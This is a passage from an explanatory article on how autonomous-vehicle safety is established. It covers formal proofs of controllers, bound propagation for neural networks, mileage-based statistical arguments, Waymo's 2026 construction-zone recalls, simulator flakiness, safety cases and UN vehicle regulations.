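| The starting state was not permitted | 9.4% | 11.2% |

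The car never missed a waypoint while the conditions held, which is encouraging. But this result comes from tests on a few thousand stretches, and the proof does not guarantee it. The safety theorem covered about 84% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 77% in AWSIM. These figures exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control had failed.

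Acceleration was one source of violations. The controller was set to limit its commands to 1 metre per second squared in either direction, and Ishii allowed 1.5 in the model to leave a margin. The recordings still contained values of up to 2.5.

Neither theorem covers obstacles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. If the planner produced a path through a parked lorry, the controller could follow it to within 20 centimetres and still satisfy both theorems.

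### Bounding the output of a neural network

A trained network has no written rules to check, but its weights are known, so engineers can calculate limits on its output. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. With bound propagation, engineers take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every resulting output.

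Take a tiny network with one input *x*, which measures the strength of glare from 0 to 1, and one output *y*, which is a steering correction:

*y* = ReLU(2*x* - 1) - ReLU(*x*)

Suppose the correction *y* must stay between -0.8 and 0.8. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, 2*x* - 1 goes from -1 to 1, so ReLU(2*x* - 1) and ReLU(*x*) both lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting one range from the other shows only that *y* lies between -1 and 1, which is too wide to prove the limit.

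The true range is only -0.5 to 0. The calculation overestimates it by treating the two terms as independent. To get -1, the first term would have to be 0, which requires *x* to be at most 0.5, and the second would have to be 1, which requires *x* to be 1.

Splitting the input range reduces this error. A split at 0.5 settles the lower half, but the upper half still gives -1 to 0.5, so it needs another split at 0.75:

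| Range of *x* | ReLU(2*x* - 1) | ReLU(*x*) | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | -0.5 to 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | -0.75 to 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | -0.5 to 0.25 |

Every bound is now within the limit, which proves the claim for all values of *x* between 0 and 1. If the limit had been 0.4, splitting could not have proved the claim, because *x* = 0.5 gives -0.5. A good tool would find that input and report it as a counterexample.

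CROWN, a widely used method, tightens the bounds by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. For inputs between -1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2 and at least *z*/2. Substituting 2*x* - 1 for *z* gives an upper line of *x* and a lower line of *x* - 0.5. Since ReLU(*x*) is *x* here, *y* lies between (*x* - 0.5) - *x* = -0.5 and *x* - *x* = 0. In this example, the lines give the exact range without any splitting, because the *x* in one term cancels the *x* in the other. A lower line with a different slope would give a looser bound, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes.

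Large networks are much harder to verify. If a picture has 1,000 values that can vary independently, cutting each value's range in two gives 2^1000, or about 10^301, combinations. Tools can instead split the problem by whether each uncertain ReLU unit is on or off, but *n* such units can produce up to 2^*n* cases.

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, held this year in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the previous round, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing if it ran out of time (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its total was therefore negative if more than one in 16 of its answers was wrong. The winner of that round combined CROWN's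 lines with splitting and ran on a graphics processor.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a working counterexample. A wrong proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

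### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) used CROWN on networks that steer a simulated car. The car, a Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, drove at a constant 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) on a highway and an urban arterial road. Each network received images from one front camera and controlled only the steering.

For each road they trained two networks, one on clear conditions only and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

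The researchers needed a set of pictures that the method could handle. At each of many points along the road, they captured one picture in clear conditions and another from exactly the same position in, for example, fog. They then blended the two:

picture(*s*) = clear + *s* × (fog - clear)

At *s* = 0 the picture is clear, at *s* = 1 it shows the full fog, and at *s* = 0.5 each pixel is halfway between the two. A single number therefore sets thousands of pixel values. The researchers divided the range of *s* into 16 parts at each point and calculated how far the steering could move from the network's output on the clear picture.

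They also had to decide how much steering error was acceptable. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At speed *v*, a small constant steering error of *e* radians moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by about *v*²*T*²*e*/(2*L*) in *T* seconds. At 20 mph, with *L* at 3.005 metres and *T* at 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees moves the car the full 0.668 metres. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120. Because the sideways movement grows with the square of speed, the tolerance at 40 mph would be a quarter as large, assuming errors last just as long.

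The researchers estimated the 1.85 seconds from highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane, then used the same figure for the arterial road. They compared the tolerance with the average steering deviation over the whole route, since a brief error in one direction may do no harm. An earlier version of their test used the worst single picture instead of the average and rejected networks that drove well.

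The next table compares these calculations with simulated drives at full fog, night and low sun. "Proved" means the average deviation stays within the tolerance at every strength of the disturbance, even if the strength changes from one point to the next.

| Network | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
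| Highway, trained on all four | 15,456 | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved |
| Arterial, trained on clear only | 50,944 | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Arterial, trained on all four | 101,888 | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; proved |

The proof and the drive agree in 10 of the 12 cases, and no network with a proof left its lane. However, the one trained on all four conditions strayed 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane on the arterial road in low sun, and the limit is also 2.19 feet. At night the same network strayed only 1.00 foot, yet it failed the proof. One possible reason is that the calculation measures only the change from the network's steering on a clear picture. It leaves out errors the network makes even on a clear picture, and this network strayed 1.30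 feet in clear conditions.

Averaging over the whole route is a more serious weakness. The calculation for the arterial road used 133 points, about 14 metres apart. Suppose low sun causes ten times the tolerated steering error at two neighbouring points and none at the other 131. The average is then 0.15 of the tolerance, so the network passes. But an error ten times the tolerance would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds if nothing corrected it. Because the theorem is about average steering, it doesn't strictly imply that the car stays in its lane.

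### Between the tested conditions

According to the study, the worst conditions can lie between the ones engineers test. For the arterial network trained only on clear pictures, the average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 at fog strength 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at strength 0.60. An engineer who calculated the deviation only at full strength would have passed the network in both conditions.

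Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. The explanation doesn't fit, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average was within the tolerance. It seems more likely that the average hid large errors at particular places, or that the car drifted to positions where the captured pictures no longer matched its view. Nobody has yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths, although the researchers plan to.

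The two disagreements in the table have a different cause. With the network trained on all four conditions, no single strength of fog or darkness pushed the average beyond the tolerance. The average exceeded it only when the strength could vary from point to point, reaching 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network actually gave these outputs on specific blended pictures, so tighter bounds would not have produced a proof. Patchy fog might have a similar effect, but darkness doesn't normally change every 14 metres.

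Because the test uses an average, an engineer can find the worst strength at each of the 133 points separately, and together those strengths make the worst combination. With ten strengths to try at each point, this takes only 1,330 runs of the network on still pictures. The researchers point out that there are 10^133 possible combinations, which is impossible to test by driving, but this comparison makes the proof sound more powerful than it is. The proof's advantage is that it also covers every strength between the ten, and the calculation takes only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

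The blends may not resemble real weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so thin fog isn't just a fainter version of thick fog. An even blend of a daytime picture and a night-time one with headlights might not look like dusk. The researchers rejected a standard formula for fog because the network reacted far more strongly to its pictures than to CARLA's, even though the two looked reasonably alike. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time.

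### How large a network the method can handle

The networks in this study had to be small because the calculation requires more computing power as a network grows. Extra layers also widen the bounds. Among networks with the same number of units, the deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. The two highway networks received pictures of only 84 by 28 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels the camera recorded.

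Small networks are also harder to train well. The researchers first trained a larger network modeled on PilotNet, the 2016 steering network, then trained the small ones to imitate it. Another 16 networks, trained the same way for the arterial road, drove 83 laps against a stricter standard, and none passed.

The largest network in the study had about as many ReLU units as its PilotNet-style teacher, roughly 107,000. Tesla and Wayve keep their production networks private, so an exact comparison with current cars is impossible. But large driving models have billions of weights, process images from several cameras, and often use more complicated operations than ReLU. For a diffusion planner, a verifier would also have to carry the bounds through every step that refines the path, and they would probably widen at each step.

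Engineers could instead prove limits on a small network within a larger system, such as the network that keeps the car in its lane. They would also need to show that the rest of the system can't turn a safe steering command into a dangerous one.

### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs is about a mathematical object. To apply the proof to a car, engineers need evidence that the car matches the object in the ways the proof depends on.

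| Proof or check | What it covers | What must also be true on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-change module | A hand-written model of one module | The model matches the code, and the path planner carries out its commands |
| Autoware's controller | Equations of motion and a set of permitted commands | The car moves as the equations describe, and the software issues only permitted commands |
| Steering network | Trained weights and a set of blended pictures | Real conditions produce similar pictures, and a small average deviation keeps the car in its lane |

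In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state the rule that if the model has a property and all the assumptions hold, the real system has the property too. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. About 54% of the labels they gave to the assumptions concerned the model, for example how it simplified the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception.

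It is difficult to show that a model matches the vehicle. Samari, Abate and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that accurate models are often unavailable. Existing models tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use. Ishii's equations, for instance, treat the wheels as rolling exactly in the direction they point, which is reasonable at low speed on dry tarmac but not on ice. Engineers can base a proof on recorded data instead, but the data are finite, and the resulting guarantee may hold only with a stated probability.

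Simulation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm designed to catch space debris. Engineers had written 20 requirements for it, and the physical hardware could not meet some that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

A proof about source code or weights also depends on the compiler and the chip working correctly. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a mistake in that translation could mean the proof doesn't hold for the program that runs. Mathematical proof has had some of its main successes in this kind of supporting software. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program requires. The operating-system kernel seL4, which controls how programs share a computer, has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

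A car could benefit from both. With seL4, a fault in the entertainment software couldn't overwrite the planner's memory, provided that engineers had configured the system to keep the two apart. But both proofs depend on a specification that people can write down. "No program may write to memory it has no permission to use" is a complete and exact requirement, and the kernel can check the permissions itself. "Stop for pedestrians" is harder to specify because it depends on recognising pedestrians. If a rule makes the car brake too late, CompCert will translate it faithfully and seL4 will run it without interference, but neither will prevent the crash.

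The proofs for CompCert and seL4 also assume working hardware, so they don't cover a particle flipping a bit. CompCert produces code for ordinary processors, not for the graphics chips that typically run large neural networks. A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded results those chips produce. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, is designed to account for rounding.

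Assumptions about perception matter most for a whole car. A car can meet the lane-change requirement and still move into a motorcyclist its sensors missed. Li and colleagues found that papers stated assumptions about perception less often when they guaranteed safety than when they guaranteed performance or the existence of a workable plan. They caution that parts of their sample are small and that authors may leave assumptions out to save space. They recommend that researchers state the sensor noise, delays and detection rates that each guarantee depends on, and test what happens when these get worse.

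Suppose a company proves that its planner will never drive the car into a stationary obstacle if perception has measured the distance to within 1 metre. If perception misses that accuracy once in a million encounters, and the fleet has ten million encounters a day, the proof will not apply to about ten encounters a day. Most of those may end harmlessly, but the company can't work out from the proof how many will. It has to measure that by driving or in simulation.

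## What road miles and simulation can show, and what an update changes

Driving on public roads tests the whole car at once, including things that proofs only assume, such as perception, tyre grip and other people's behaviour. But deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that a short test provides almost no evidence about the death rate.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is *e*^(-λ*n*). That chance is about 5% when *n* is 3/λ (the exact multiplier is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 2.996). Driving this far without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below λ.

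Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The figure changes with the human death rate, which NHTSA estimated at 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. If one death occurs during the test, the multiplier rises from 2.996 to 4.74.

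| Human rate to beat, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 1.20 (2024) | 250 million | 395 million |
| 1.06 (first half of 2025) | 283 million | 448 million |

These distances show only that the fleet is no worse than the human average. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes far more miles. The relative error in a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k* at 95% confidence, so it falls to 20% at about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would reach that count after 8.8 billion miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock give.

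Testing an injury rate takes much less driving because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which a fleet could rule out by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### Arguments about very low failure rates

The computer scientists Butler and Finelli had studied the same problem in aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that nobody could measure by testing a failure rate as low as once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. They also rejected the common shortcut of using programs written by two teams and assuming that they fail independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would mean that both fail together only once in ten billion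 hours, but testing the independence would take as long as testing the whole system.

The target is easier to test for cars than for aircraft. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. A company can run thousands of cars at once, so a large fleet can reach the required mileage in a year or two, which was never possible for a new aircraft design.

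Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered what someone should believe after a long run without failure if they initially had no opinion about the failure rate and treated every rate as equally likely. After *n* miles without a failure, the probability of driving another *m* miles without one is *n*/(*n* + *m*). This is one half when *m* equals *n*, so after a hundred million miles without a failure, there is only an even chance of driving the next hundred million without one.

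Most engineers start with some opinion of a system's safety, because they know how carefully the team built it and how it performed in simulated tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to account for this knowledge. An assessor states only the part of their belief that they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about the rest.

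Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles. The odds that the car meets this goal are then 9 to 1. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human, because that kind of bad car is the hardest to detect. Such a car has a 44% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car at a tenth of the human rate has a 92% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, the odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. That distance is about a quarter of the 250 million miles in the simple calculation.

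If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the same method requires 273 million miles, slightly more than the simple calculation does. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, which somebody has to justify with evidence from outside the road test.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far enough to make some of these comparisons. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the company's figures as of June 2026: more than 170 million miles without a driver, with 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of about 92%. By November the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

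In a 2025 paper covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same areas, correcting for unreported injuries and adjusting for where Waymo's cars drive within each city. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

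Serious crashes are rare, so the ratio of human crashes to fleet crashes is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 39. The ratio is 13, but chance strongly affects a count as small as three, so the 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 4 to 63. Even the lower end would be a large improvement on human driving.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo chooses the human benchmark, and the result depends on the correction for unreported injuries. The human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars with poor brakes, so part of Waymo's advantage may not come from the software's skill. The 2025 paper also covered only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway rides Waymo began offering to the public that November.

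Outside checks partly support the company. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road, so the number of crashes alone doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

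Waymo's record is still too short to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even if nobody had died in 170 million miles, the upper 95% limit would be 1.76 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. With one death, the limit would be 2.79. The count depends on which crashes are included. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised the original following-distance formula, has argued that Waymo's mileage can't yet support a claim about deaths.

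### An average and a single decision

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate measures only how often crashes happen over millions of miles of mixed driving. A pedestrian could not use it to predict whether the car in front of her is about to stop.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose closed lanes make up one mile in 10,000, and the car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would rise by only 1%, too little for any fleet to detect, even though road workers in those lanes would be in far more danger.

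Some dangerous behaviour doesn't enter the crash statistics. In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 11 times without a collision or an injury, so those drives counted as safe miles.

### Scenario coverage

Simulation lets engineers focus on rare situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of every 100,000 encounters with a car. Engineers can simulate 10,000 of these sudden steps. If the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them, or 0.2%, its overall rate is 0.2% of one in 100,000, or one collision in 50 million encounters. Measuring the same rate on the road would take hundreds of millions of encounters and injure several people.

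The calculation depends on the one in 100,000 figure, which has to be measured on real roads. If pedestrians step out three times as often as that, the collision rate will be three times the estimate. A situation nobody has thought of is never simulated, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

Engineers can roughly estimate how likely the next unusual event is to be of a kind they haven't recorded. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 200 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is then about 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events, because they could count a mattress, a ladder and a sofa as three kinds or group them all as "object on road". It also assumes that future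 driving resembles past driving, so a company that moves onto freeways or into a snowy city has to start counting again.

### Realism

A simulator also has to resemble the road closely enough for its results to apply to real driving. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* distinguishes accuracy (how close the simulated result is to the real one on average) from precision (how little it varies between runs). A precise simulator can still be inaccurate. For example, if its tyres grip too well on wet roads, the simulated car will stop 3 metres sooner than a real car would in every run.

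Most developers can use simulation without copying the world exactly. To test whether the planner leaves enough room for a cyclist, they can give it the cyclist's position directly and skip the camera pictures. Testing perception is harder because a neural network may react to details of a generated picture that a person wouldn't notice. In the fog experiment, a steering network responded very differently to two kinds of artificial fog that looked alike.

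Engineers can check how realistic a simulator is by repeating some of its tests on a closed track. If the real car stops within 20 centimetres of its simulated position in 50 braking tests on dry tarmac, they have good reason to trust the simulator for similar tests, but they have learnt little about how well it simulates braking on ice.

### When the same test gives different results

Many driving simulators, including CARLA, run on video game engines. These engines repeatedly calculate how objects move over a short time step, then draw the scene. To keep a game smooth on slow computers, the engine often makes each step as long as the previous picture took to draw. A busy computer therefore takes longer steps, which can change how objects move.

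A simulated car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 12 metres per second should stop in exactly 12 metres. A simple physics engine moves the car at its old speed for each whole time step before reducing the speed, so the car always goes slightly too far. It stops after 12.12 metres with steps of 0.02 seconds, and after 12.30 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. If the steps get longer when the computer is busy, the same test can therefore give stopping distances 18 centimetres apart. A fixed step removes this cause of variation, but thread scheduling can still change the order of events.

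The game-engine study measured how much paths in CARLA varied when the same scenes, with cars and pedestrians, were repeated. Its researchers considered a deviation of 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in a city, but under some conditions paths deviated from their average by as much as 59 centimetres.

Such a difference can change a test result. Suppose a car must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a pedestrian, and it leaves 1.6 metres on average. If its path shifts 59 centimetres towards the pedestrian in one run, it leaves only 1.01 metres and fails, although the driving software has not changed.

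Programmers call a test flaky if its result changes between identical runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study by Amini and colleagues that measured how common flaky tests are in simulated driving. Depending on the setup, 4% to 68% of the tests showed "soft" flakiness, a milder form, and in some setups up to 74% showed "hard" flakiness. Rerunning the tests changed the number of failures the researchers found.

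Flaky tests also make faults harder to trace. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test and runs it again, keeping each cut if the failure still occurs. A ten-minute drive might shrink to the eight seconds needed to reproduce the failure. But suppose the failure appears in only 30% of runs. After a cut that doesn't affect the failure, three runs in a row will still show no failure about a third of the time, and the program will wrongly treat the removed part as necessary. It needs nine runs per cut to reduce this risk below 5%.

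Valle and colleagues developed a version that compares the results of repeated runs statistically and saves time by postponing some of the repeats. They tested it on two systems: software that assigns lifts to passengers, which makes random choices itself, and a small wheeled robot with a neural network, whose variation came mostly from the simulator and message system. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because fewer things in them could vary. Neither system was a car, so the method may work less well in traffic, where other drivers react.

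### Passing for the wrong reason

A car can also pass every run of a reliable test and still lack the ability the test was meant to check. Koopman and Wagner (2018) raise this problem in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, and they want evidence that the car did the right thing for the right reason.

Suppose engineers pull a child-sized dummy across a test track on a small platform, and the car stops in all 50 trials. Its network may have recognised a child, or it may have recognised the platform, which was present every time. If it recognised the platform, the car would not stop for a real child, and another 50 such trials would not reveal this. The rule of three does not account for such errors, because it assumes that test conditions match those on the road.

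Engineers can vary the test by hiding the platform, changing the dummy's clothes or sending the platform across alone. They can also look inside the software. In a modular system, they could require perception to report a pedestrian at least 30 metres away, with roughly the right speed, and fail the trial if the car stopped without such a report. An end-to-end model may have no separate pedestrian report to inspect. A vision-language-action model could mention a child in its text, but experiments on Alpamayo have shown that its text predicts its path poorly.

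### What an update does to old evidence

All of this evidence concerns the software the company tested. Waymo drove its 170 million miles with many versions of its software, so its crash record describes the average performance of those versions, most of which no longer run on any car.

One version of the software seldom drives far enough to prove much about deaths. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 800,000 miles daily and need 312 days to reach 250 million miles. The software that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was about 11 weeks old when the company began to replace it. In that time, the hypothetical fleet would drive about 62 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would be enough to establish only that the death rate was below 4.9 per 100 million miles, four times the human rate.

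Discarding all the old miles after every update would be too strict. If programmers change only the text on the passenger screen, and the operating system isolates that program from the driving software, nearly all the evidence still applies. Changing a braking rule affects the evidence about braking and anything that depends on it, such as how closely other drivers follow. Retraining a network can change all its weights, in which case a proof about the old weights no longer applies, though engineers can run the same proof tool on the new ones.

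The previous version's record can also support the initial confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. An assessor might reason that the old version was very safe and that the update probably did no harm, but the second claim needs its own evidence. Waymo's school-bus update changed only how the cars predicted other people's intentions, yet it caused a fault in how they behaved at a stop.

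Companies can look for such side effects by running the old and new versions through the same library of scenes. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 100,000 scenes. The new one corrects 60 of those failures but fails in 10 scenes that the old one passed. Total failures fall from 100 to 50, but engineers should still examine the 10 new ones individually. If 1% of the tests are flaky, up to 1,000 results may change by chance, and the 10 new failures will be hard to find among them. Repeatable simulation is therefore especially valuable for checking updates.

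Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, so engineers also need simulated road users who do, and the result depends on how realistic those reactions are.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes show how hard it is to tell whether an update has worked. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations.

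On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode into a construction zone that month, said that there were signs and police lights ahead and that the car "sped up". Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles (recall 26E035).

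The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, gives more detail. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

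Neither filing says how many closures the new software had handled before Waymo's cars returned to the freeways. That number matters more than the mileage, because driving on an open road doesn't test how the software handles closures. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 3,000 without entering any.

The cars then began entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

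Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, Boursorama's French translation of a Reuters report, gives these details from Waymo's second filing. Like Waymo's first remedy for floods, the restriction reduced how often the cars met the hazard but did not change how they responded to it.

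California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. According to CBS News, the department pointed out that the new incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed the second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and both generations of its driving system. At the end of November it was still working on the remedy.

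Waymo counted 13 entries into closures in April and May and 11 in October and November. As with the school-bus fix, these counts don't show how well the June update worked, because the company has not published how many closures the cars encountered in each period. The update clearly did not prevent enough entries to satisfy the DMV, which considered the danger to construction workers and acted without waiting for a crash.

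The dates also show that errors in a fleet with identical software aren't independent, which weakens the simple calculation of miles. All 13 entries in spring happened on three days, and on one of those days seven cars did the same thing. Similarly, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in 2023. If about four cars enter each bad closure, 13 entries are roughly equivalent to three independent ones. The long gaps between clusters are also less reassuring than they look, since a fleet can drive millions of good miles because it hasn't encountered another confusing closure.

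Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo can keep testing there in the meantime with a specialist behind the wheel. The cars can encounter the closures it needs during those tests, but the specialist has to intervene before anyone is in danger, and engineers must then estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

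### What a safety case adds

Crash rates, simulations and proofs each support a different claim, and engineers have to show that together they cover the whole car. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They divide a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover.

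For example, the claim "the car does not drive into closed freeway lanes" might rest on four others:

- The car recognises signs that close a ramp.
- It recognises a line of cones, even with wide gaps.
- It treats a closed lane as more important to avoid than a slow vehicle ahead.
- If it enters a closed lane anyway, it slows down and gets help.

The events in Phoenix contradict the first claim, and those in the Bay Area contradict either the second or the third, though Waymo's filing does not establish which. A safety case in this form would show engineers which evidence an update affects. If they retrain the network that detects cones, they have to renew the evidence for the second claim but may be able to keep the evidence that remote assistants answer promptly.

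UL 4600 also asks companies to choose measurements that would show during normal operation whether a claim is false. For example, a company could set a limit of one entry per 10,000 closures and reopen the argument if its cars exceeded that limit. Such measurements catch problems like Waymo's before they appear in injury statistics.

The main danger is that people write a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent assessor who looks for counterexamples reduces this danger, but only if the company shares its failures as well as its successes.

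### What the UN rules require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe hosts the forum where many countries agree on common vehicle regulations. Countries that apply these regulations approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo's freeway problem came before a state permit office and the federal recall system.

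UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must document the system's design and hazards and let an authority audit its safety management, and the system must pass tests on a track and on public roads.

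For some tests, the regulation bases the required performance on a model of a competent and careful human driver. If another car cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the model driver's car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow. The automated car must avoid every collision that the model driver would avoid, so engineers can calculate in advance which tests it has to pass.

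Updates come under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved, and record the assessment. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. An identification number links the software on each car to the approval it relies on. The rule would have required the manufacturer to assess an update like the one that changed Waymo's predictions near school buses, but the manufacturer could still have judged it harmless.

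A UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026. It adds a safety case to the kinds of evidence that Regulation 157 already uses, and it requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report what goes wrong. No number of miles without a death is enough for approval, because a manufacturer also has to explain why its tests, simulations and audits justify confidence in the particular software it wants to put on the road. It must keep checking that explanation after the cars are in use.

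## How runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres limit behaviour

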